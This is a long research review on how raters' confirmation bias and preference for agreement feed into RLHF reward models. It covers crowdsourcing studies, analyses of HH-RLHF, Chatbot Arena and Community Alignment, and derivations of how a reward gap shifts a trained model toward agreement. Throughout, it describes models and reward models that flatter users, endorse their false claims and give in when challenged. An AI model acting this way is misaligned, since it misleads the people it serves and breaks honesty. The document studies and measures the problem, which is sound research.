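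A worker's general politics only roughly indicates what they think about gun control. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018) proposed asking workers about each topic directly. They chose ten controversies, including abortion and capital punishment, and found four opinionated statements on each, two for and two against. Workers would label every statement as "biased" or "neutral", using written guidelines and examples. They would then say how strongly they agreed with a central claim on each topic, such as that abortion should be legal.

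Hube and his colleagues predicted that people would see statements they agreed with as neutral, and Gemalmaz and Yin report that Hube's full study in 2019 found this. As with facts and opinions, agreeing with a statement is no reason to call its wording neutral. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, add that the workers with stronger opinions were more likely to show bias, much as Koehler had found with science students. The 2019 study is better evidence than the gun-control experiment that beliefs affect labels, because it compares workers' labels with their opinions on the same topics.

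Judging whether a statement is true is closer to what raters do when they compare chatbot responses. La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020) found in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* that workers tended to trust political content that matched their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. Some of this could be reasonable reliance on prior beliefs, unlike in the tasks about facts and neutral wording.

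A later experiment by an overlapping group did not confirm the pattern. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) reanalysed older ratings of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians and saw a slight trend for workers, especially Republicans, to overrate statements from their own side. They then published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting new ratings of the same statements from 302 workers. They found no significant evidence in the new ratings that errors depended on whether the worker's party matched the speaker's (p = 0.11).

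Workers who liked the speaker more did tend to overrate the statement's truth (correlation 0.25). People may like a politician because they agree with them, so this result doesn't rule out confirmation bias. A party label is also a crude measure of whether someone believes a particular claim. But the result suggests that researchers should be careful about inferring bias from party membership alone.

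The workers in both rounds also rated statements as truer than the experts did. In the older data, the average worker judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's, because partisan suspicion offset some of this general credulity. Removing only the partisan bias from such ratings could therefore make some of them less accurate.

Most labelling projects could not run any of these checks because they don't record what the workers believe. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) reviewed three years of papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference for *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*. They found that researchers typically didn't consider cognitive biases as a possible cause of poor data, although such biases may often have affected the workers.

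### Reminders, discussion and looking things up

In their 2019 study, Hube and his colleagues also tested ways to reduce the bias. According to Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, these were a reminder that bias was possible, nudges tailored to the individual worker, and a method that asks workers to predict what others will answer. Gemalmaz and Yin cite the study as evidence that making workers aware of their own bias reduces it. Telling people to be fair had only a weak effect in the 1984 experiments, but the two results need not conflict, because workers may learn something from a warning about their own views that they don't learn from a request to be fair.

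Discussion between people who disagree might make them consider the opposite. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, tested this with 331 workers who sorted political statements into facts and opinions. Some worked alone. The others each gave an answer, saw a partner's answer, discussed it for up to two minutes and then answered again. Random pairing produced 47 pairs with opposing politics and 68 with similar politics.

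Neither kind of discussion significantly changed accuracy (p = 0.19), and this held for liberals and conservatives separately. The pairs exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average. Duan and colleagues suggest that two minutes was too short for people to understand an unfamiliar viewpoint, and that workers could not learn that their partner had been right because nobody told them the correct answers. The experiment also used accuracy as its measure of bias, so it would not have shown whether discussion made people's mistakes less partisan without making them less frequent.

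In the same paper, the researchers also tested discussion on a task with no political content. They trained workers to tell apart two styles of computer-generated faces, teaching some to notice skin colour and others hair colour. Discussion did seem to help a little here, but partners with different training helped no more than partners with the same training.

Longer or larger discussions may produce more agreement. Reissman's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree on Controversial Content* describes an experiment with over 600 people in which those who classified controversial social media posts in groups reached near-perfect agreement. Their classifications were not necessarily more accurate, though.

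Another option is to use a pool of workers with different politics without having them talk to one another. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues told workers they were moderating a real website and had them decide whether tweets from a Russian disinformation campaign were political. Combining the labels of people with different politics worked best, although the researchers call their evidence preliminary. This fits the voting example, in which an even pool labels the conservative opinion correctly more often than a lopsided one.

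A mixed pool can't correct a mistake that both sides make unless workers get new information. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had workers rate how misleading several hundred news articles were. One group only read each article. A second had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. A third reviewed links the second group had collected, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives.

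Searching and reviewing links both reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. The group that did its own searching came closest to the judgments of professional journalists, even though its members could have searched only for evidence that suited them. In that group, the average rating of 16 or more workers predicted another journalist's rating better than the average of three journalists did.

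Only 28% of the workers assigned to the searching task passed the qualification stage before the rating, compared with 41% of those who just read the articles, so part of the improvement may come from selecting more careful workers.

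## Whether existing preference datasets reward agreement

The crowd workers in these experiments labelled single statements, but reward models learn from comparisons between chatbot responses. Several large collections of these comparisons are public, so researchers can check whether people tend to prefer the response that agrees with the user. In the collections they have examined, people usually do, but the preference ranges from substantial to almost none.

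The researcher Ajeya Cotra and others had suggested that training on human ratings might teach models to please people at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the ratings, and their analysis is the usual source for the claim that human preference data reward sycophancy.

### Breaking a preference into 23 features

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each comparison, GPT-4 answered questions such as which response was more truthful, better written or funnier, with the option of calling them about equal. This gave 23 features, each scored +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if neither did.

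The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from the features:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is the value of a feature and each α is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward split into interpretable features. The Bayesian fit started from the assumption that every weight is close to zero and moved each one only as far as the comparisons justified. On comparisons not used in the fit, the formula predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so these rough labels captured most of what a reward model could learn from the dataset.

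Other things being equal, responses that matched the user's beliefs won more often, and so did truthful responses. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response won, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone predicted choices better.

Each feature had a modest effect, changing the chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. A response that stood out in only one respect therefore won at most about 56% of the time, equivalent to a reward advantage of 0.24. The features' weights are added together, so opposing features can cancel. If agreement and truthfulness both had the largest weight, a response endorsing the brain myth would tie with a more truthful one correcting it.

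The main weakness is the broad definition of agreement. GPT-4 judged which response better matched the user's stated or implied "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A request for a vegetarian recipe states a preference, so a lentil recipe matches it better than a beef recipe. Some of the weight on agreement may therefore be a reward for doing what the user asked. The formula also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong.

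### What the reward model had learned

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, whose training data included HH-RLHF. They gave it the misconceptions described earlier, each paired with a persuasive defence and a correction.

The reward model scored the defence of the misconception higher than a one-sentence correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the defence was a full paragraph that the researchers had selected from 4,096 drafts for its high score on a related reward model. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored the correction higher. But for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

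The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true. The brain myth falls in the third-easiest group. The hardest group includes some debatable statements, such as the claim that processed food has made diets worse than they used to be. The researchers warn that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true, so some choices counted as sycophantic may be defensible.

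The researchers used best-of-N sampling to test the effect of selecting responses by these scores. They drew 32 responses per prompt from a model trained only to be helpful and used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured whether responses praised arguments the user liked, gave wrong answers the user had suggested, or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Choosing from more responses reduced the last two kinds of sycophancy.

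However, the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers began the conversation with a request for honesty. It could evidently distinguish the more honest responses, but without that request it scored them too low.

In a harsher test, the researchers told a model to deceive the user and sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception. For the hardest group of misconceptions, the response the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always selected a truthful response when there was one would have selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

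Reinforcement learning gave mixed results too. Biased praise and repeated mistakes increased over Claude 2's training. With an older reward model, biased praise and wrong answers increased, but repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. These results fit a reward that favours both truth and agreement, where the prompt determines which of the two affects the outcome.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

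Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta took account of whether the user was right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses, which the researchers converted into pairs.

An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or something else, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The main measure was how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

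| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable response wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement positive but weak. It looks somewhat stronger in the last column, which is calculated from their figures. A reward model learns little about agreement from two responses that agree with the user equally, so the pairs that differ in agreement matter most. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, evaluators preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of those pairs, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.36. Unlike the weights in the 23-feature analysis, this figure doesn't adjust for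 other differences, and the more agreeable response may also have been better written or more relevant.

The same issue affects the results for unwarranted agreement, where a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred response had this fault in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response had it in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. The differences are only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points, but when just one response had the fault, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. A rater who cared mainly about accuracy should choose it well under half the time.

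Raters also had a good reason to prefer agreeable responses, because some of the less agreeable ones disputed true claims. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two responses challenged a valid claim, voters rejected it about 74% of the time. A developer would want to keep this preference, which was much stronger than the voters' preference for unwarranted agreement.

### Where the preference is strongest

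The margins vary widely with the kind of claim. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
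| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF fairly well, where the margin was about 15 points for valid claims and 3.4 for invalid moral ones, but not Chatbot Arena, where invalid moral claims had the largest margin in the table.

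One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Someone who has described a quarrel with a friend may not want to vote for the response that says they were in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these voters may choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. But the datasets also contain different people and claims, and Chatbot Arena usually compares responses from two models. Comparing +23.4 with −2.3 therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

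For invalid factual claims, American annotators in Community Alignment also preferred the more agreeable response, with a margin of +10.1. This is a rough estimate because it rests on 375 pairs, or about 125 choices among four responses. For contested claims that users made about themselves, the same annotators preferred the less agreeable response, with a margin of −14.2.

The margin also varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 when the user made a valid claim and seemed closed to disagreement, but −3.5 when the user made an invalid claim and seemed open to disagreement. Some people who welcome correction appear to vote for it. In HH-RLHF, however, the margin for invalid claims from users who seemed open was still +6.7.

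The margin was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5) but larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8). Training only on votes like Chatbot Arena's might therefore reward agreement most where a mistake would do the most harm.

All these figures depend on an AI grader. It matched the majority human judgment of whether a response agreed inappropriately on 92% of 299 examples. Different AI graders were less consistent with one another: any two of three graders gave the same answer about which response was more agreeable, or whether they tied, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three still found a positive overall margin in every dataset. Random grading errors would usually make a real preference look smaller, so the overall result is fairly secure, but the individual rows of the table are less so.

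### Comfort and hedging in four datasets

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a response protects the user's self-image. It can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting a doubtful premise. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets (PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback) and to 10,000 random prompts from HH-RLHF.

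| Share of responses | Preferred, advice | Rejected, advice | Preferred, HH-RLHF | Rejected, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings or perspective | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Hedge or give indirect guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accept the user's premise | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and hedging were statistically significant but small. The difference in accepting the premise, the closest of the three to endorsing a false belief, was not significant. A preference for comforting language may have little to do with confirmation bias, since a response can sympathise with someone's worry and still correct the belief behind it. Hedging can also be honest when the answer is uncertain.

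Combining the advice requests hides any differences between the three datasets. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used 1,404 requests, of which 946 came from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. If the later set had a similar mix, the result mostly reflects PRISM. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI system, so they are not direct evidence of human bias.

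### A general preference or a local one

This evidence could mean that people generally like responses that agree with them, so human feedback trains models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues favour another reading, that the preference appears only with certain claims, users and instructions.

The results from Community Alignment are strong evidence against a universal preference for agreement, because the margin in favor of agreement is close to zero and is negative for several kinds of doubtful claim. Cheng and colleagues' null result on accepting premises is further evidence against one. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, however, the preference extends beyond harmless cases to contested claims and, on average, to responses that should have corrected the user. The evidence best supports a modest preference for agreement that some ways of collecting data largely avoid. Nobody has yet isolated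 which feature of Community Alignment explains its near-zero margin.

Even if raters prefer agreement only when the user's claim is valid, a reward model could still learn the general habit of rewarding agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn about. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid, and raters choose the agreeing response 70% of the time for these but only 40% of the time for the rest, which are false. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 64% of all comparisons.

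A reward model that could detect false claims would give agreement an advantage of 0.85 when the user is right and a disadvantage of 0.41 when the user is wrong. A model that couldn't would learn a single advantage of 0.58 and apply it even to false claims, for which raters mostly chose the correction. Real reward models probably fall between the two. The Claude 2 reward model did worse on harder misconceptions, as one would expect if it rewarded corrections mainly where it could detect the error.

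Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human comparisons but didn't train a model on them, so they couldn't test whether this habit develops. Finding that the labels don't favor agreement wouldn't settle that question either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI-generated comparisons used to train OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. Preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally. When only one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

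Yet training on these comparisons made the model much more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this stage of training and 32% of the time afterwards.

The cause seems to have been which models wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to such challenges about 14% of the time, and the small one less than 1%. The trained model apparently picked up this difference from text that had nothing to do with giving in. When the researchers swapped the labels in that part of the data, making the small model's responses the preferred ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

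No human belief was involved in this, so a model can become sycophantic after preference training even if no rater favoured agreement. Human comparisons might also pass on sycophancy if people prefer responses from more capable models for good reasons and those models give in more easily. Blank and colleagues did not test this on human ratings.

### Whose belief the rater was favouring

These analyses compare the response with what the user said, but confirmation bias concerns what the rater believes. HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment don't record whether the rater believed the claim in the prompt.

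A small model shows why this matters. Take a pair in which one response repeats a myth and the other corrects it:

log-odds of choosing the myth = a + s × b + u × p

- b is the rater's belief: +1 for the myth, −1 for the truth.
- p is the prompt: +1 if it states the myth, −1 if it states the truth, 0 if it takes no side.
- s is the strength of self-agreement, and u the strength of user-agreement.
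- a covers everything else about the two responses, such as evidence and style.

When raters judge responses to their own prompts, b normally equals p, so the ratings reveal little more than the sum s + u. If that sum is 0.7 and a is zero, people who state the myth choose the response that repeats it 67% of the time, whether the 0.7 comes entirely from self-agreement or entirely from user-agreement.

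The two explanations make opposite predictions about a rater who knows the truth and reads a prompt from someone who believes the myth. This rater would choose the myth 33% of the time under pure self-agreement and 67% of the time under pure user-agreement. A developer should look for better-informed raters if the problem is self-agreement, but should probably change the instructions if it is user-agreement.

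Chatbot Arena mostly has this problem. HH-RLHF has a further problem because its instructions asked workers to judge as if they were the user, so u could be positive even if the workers were unbiased.

In Sharma and colleagues' misconception test, every prompt stated a misconception, and the researchers didn't record what the raters believed. A rater who chose the false response may have already believed the misconception, sympathised with the user or found the argument convincing.

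PRISM offers more information than most datasets. It surveyed participants about their background and what they want from an AI system, and linked the answers to their ratings. Researchers can therefore test whether different kinds of people reward different answers, much as Gemalmaz and Yin compared liberal and conservative workers. But background, like party, is only a rough guide to whether someone holds a particular belief. Participants also rated responses in their own conversations, so the views in their prompts will usually match their beliefs.

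### A study that could separate the two

A study to measure both tendencies would begin by asking raters whether they believe each of a long list of claims, some true and some false, and how sure they are. Raters should answer these questions days before the rating, so that the questions don't reveal its purpose. Each rater would then compare pairs of responses to prompts written by other people. For each pair, a third of the raters would see a prompt that states the myth, another third would see one that states the truth, and the rest would see one that takes no side. The two responses would have to make sense after any of the three prompts and be similar in length and quality.

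With raters who believe the myth and raters who don't, this gives six combinations of belief and prompt. Comparing raters with different beliefs on the same prompt would estimate s, and comparing similar raters on different prompts would estimate u. To detect a difference of five percentage points between two combinations with 80% probability, the study would need about 1,600 comparisons in each, or roughly 9,400 in total. That is fewer than the 15,000 in the HH-RLHF analysis, though repeated ratings by the same people would increase the number needed.

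Researchers could also randomly assign raters different instructions, telling some to choose the more accurate response and others to judge as if they were the user. Another group could write their own prompts, to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when raters do so. Training a separate reward model on each group's comparisons would show how much each arrangement changes the reward gap.

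The effect of beliefs is difficult to test because researchers can't randomly assign people to have believed the brain myth since school. Believers might also read less carefully or know less about science, and either could affect their ratings. Researchers could instead create new beliefs, as Duan and colleagues did by teaching workers different ways to classify faces. Raters could read one of two conflicting accounts of an obscure subject before judging responses about it, and learn the truth afterwards. Beliefs acquired in ten minutes may have less influence than long-held ones, so the study would need both kinds.

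## A mathematical account of how biased comparisons change a model

If such a study found that raters favour responses that match their own beliefs, a developer would still need to know how this affects the trained model. Shapira and colleagues first took the reward as given and calculated how training on it changes the model's behaviour. They then calculated what the raters' comparisons must look like to produce such a reward.

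The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to match any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the results predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### How training reweights the starting model

The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, after subtracting 1/β times its KL divergence from the starting model. For any given prompt, one formula gives the best policy:

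new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, e is about 2.718, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training keeps the same possible responses as the starting model and changes how often each one comes up. A higher reward means a larger multiplier, and a larger β widens the differences between multipliers.

A short calculation shows why no other policy does better. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(new probability / starting probability) + ln Z]. With that expression in place of the reward, the objective for any candidate policy becomes

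(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL divergence of the candidate from the reweighted policy

The first term is the same for every candidate. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the reweighted policy is optimal.

Suppose the starting model, given the prompt about the unused ninety percent of the brain, accepts the myth in 30% of its responses and corrects it in 70%. Every correction has a reward of 0, and every agreeing response has a reward of 0.405, which makes its multiplier 1.5 at β = 1. The new weights are 0.7 for correcting and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for agreeing. They add up to 1.15, so the trained model accepts the myth 0.45 / 1.15 ≈ 39% of the time.

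When all responses of the same kind have the same reward, as in this example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × reward gap). Here, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7.

### When agreement becomes more common

Responses of the same kind usually differ in reward, so the general rule needs an average. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

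change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger multipliers than correcting ones. It equals the average of A × e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, minus the product of the averages of A and e^(βr) over the same responses. In the brain example this is 0.45 − 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.105. Dividing by Z (1.15) gives 0.091, the rise from 30% to 39%.

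The same result takes a more useful form when every response either agrees or corrects:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

- p is the share of responses that agree before training.
- m₁ is the average multiplier of the agreeing responses.
- m₀ is the average multiplier of the correcting responses.

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, a condition that the paper also uses to derive a penalty on agreement.

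The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and shrinks towards zero as its agreement rate approaches 0% or 100%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost no effect on a model that stays confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. This is true under weak pressure, but strong pressure can make such a model agree much more often. If a model agrees 1% of the time and the reward gap is 1.386, agreement rises to 4% at β = 1 and to 39% at β = 3.

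Weak pressure also simplifies the formula. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change becomes

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Neither β nor p(1 − p) can be negative, so the sign of the reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls. For the brain example, the approximation gives a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact value of 9.1.

Under strong pressure, the average reward gap can be a poor guide because the exponential gives very high rewards disproportionate weight. If every correction of the brain myth has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, perhaps unusually charming ones, have a reward of 5, then agreeing responses average 0.25 and the reward gap is −0.75. At β = 0.3, agreement falls from 30% to 27%, consistent with the negative gap. At β = 1, it rises to 57%, and the charming falsehoods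 make up half of what the model writes. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained version of the model, would miss this increase in agreement.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of responses matters. The change in agreement is N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. In the first brain example, every agreeing response outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns an agreeing response whenever the draws include one. Agreement rises from 30% to 51% with two draws and to 94% with eight, and these results would be the same if the reward gap were 0.001 instead of 0.405. Random labelling errors that shrink the gap therefore offer no protection in this extreme case, though they offer some when the rewards of the two kinds of response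 overlap, as they normally do.

### From comparisons to the reward gap

To trace the gap back to the raters, take an agreeing response and a correcting one, and let P be the chance that a rater chooses the agreeing one. The penalty used to fit the reward model is lowest when the predicted chance equals P. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that happens when

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = ln(P / (1 − P))

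The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response. Averaging both sides over all such mixed pairs turns the left-hand side into the reward gap:

reward gap = average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response

The paper's theorem states only that the two have the same sign, but its proof shows that they are equal. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, do not appear in the equation.

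Now suppose that raters who believe the brain myth choose the agreeing response 80% of the time, and other raters 30% of the time. The starting model again agrees in 30% of its responses, and rewards are equal within each kind. If 40% of the raters believe the myth, the agreeing response wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% of comparisons, and the gap is zero. Other mixtures of raters give these results:

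| Raters who believe the myth | Agreeing response wins | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.847 | 16% | 3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.405 | 39% | 59% |
| All | 80% | 1.386 | 63% | 96% |

The tipping point is below half because believers in this example favour agreement more strongly than the others favour correction. The same training nearly eliminates the myth in the first row and entrenches it in the last two, so optimisation is not harmful in itself.

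The bottom row also applies when prompt authors judge the responses to their own prompts. If only believers write prompts that state the myth, everyone who rates the responses to those prompts is a believer, even if very few people in the population believe the myth.

A 60% win rate could come from a pool in which 60% of raters believe the myth, or from a pool of identical raters who each choose the response that agrees with it 60% of the time. A reward model cannot distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a proof that choices between two responses cannot reveal the different types of rater. Identifying those types requires rankings of at least three responses.

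### Rare strong preferences, and preferences that no score fits

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten responses that accept the brain myth offer harmless exercises, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth recommends large doses of caffeine pills, and raters choose it 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.405 for the exercises and −4.595 for the pills, so the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095.

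A win rate, such as the 59% for more agreeable responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, therefore makes a positive gap likely but does not guarantee one.

In this example, the negative gap lowers agreement only while β is below about 0.1, because the policy can get more reward by dropping the pills and keeping the exercises. At β = 1, agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. Rare strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones in the average reward, while the mild ones can still have more influence on the trained model.

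A preference is "strong" here if raters almost always make the same choice, even if they don't feel strongly about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrate the difference in *Distributional Preference Learning* with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but poorer users badly need the information. Each comparison records only which response someone chose, so training on the comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less.

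"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's belief in the brain myth fits that definition. The paper proves that when hidden context is present and the pairs for comparison are chosen uniformly at random, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

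The analysis of the gap so far assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires log-odds to be additive. If the log-odds are 1 for choosing response A over B and 2 for B over C, they must be 3 for A over C. Real preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Across pairs of one agreeing response and one correction, the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response is 0.316, so agreeing responses should score higher on average. In the best-fitting scores, however, they score 0.066 lower. The positive average comes mainly from the strong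 preference for b over d, and the fit cannot put b far above d without getting the other comparisons badly wrong.

They also show how bad the fit can be before the prediction becomes unsafe:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

- ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs.
- δ is a limit on how lopsided the choices are: every probability, real and fitted, lies between δ and 1 − δ.

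If the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.02 / 0.09 = 0.22. An average log-odds of 0.405 then guarantees a gap of at least 0.18. With an average error of four points, the term grows to 0.44, which exceeds 0.405, so the gap may still be positive but is no longer guaranteed to be.

### Measuring the gap in reward models

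The derivation does not show whether real reward models have a positive gap. To find out, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a test set published by Sharma and colleagues. Most of the questions came from collections of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

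For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They had picked models trained on human comparisons and not AI feedback.

Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Some of the cases where agreement scored higher may be harmless, because the test set includes a few questions with no right answer. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

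The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

This outcome partly follows from the method, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But it was not inevitable, because the gap was measured on responses that another model had written on instruction, half of them deliberately sycophantic, and it still predicted what happened when the reward model chose among ordinary responses.

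The researchers also found that a version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original. That comparison pools all the prompts, so it does not show that training raised agreement where the gap was positive and lowered it elsewhere.

Overall agreement can hide large, opposite changes on different prompts. Suppose the gap is 1.386 on 35% of prompts and −1.386 on the rest, and the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time on both groups. At β = 1, overall agreement falls slightly, to 28%. At β = 3 it rises to 34%, but the model now agrees 96% of the time on the first group and less than 1% on the second. A mixture like this could help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N reduced some forms of sycophancy even though their reward model often scored falsehoods highly.

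The three reward models in this experiment were old and small by current standards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a public ranking. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion, which removed cases where the model didn't have the answer. They then added a suggestion from the user and scored the answers again.

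| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

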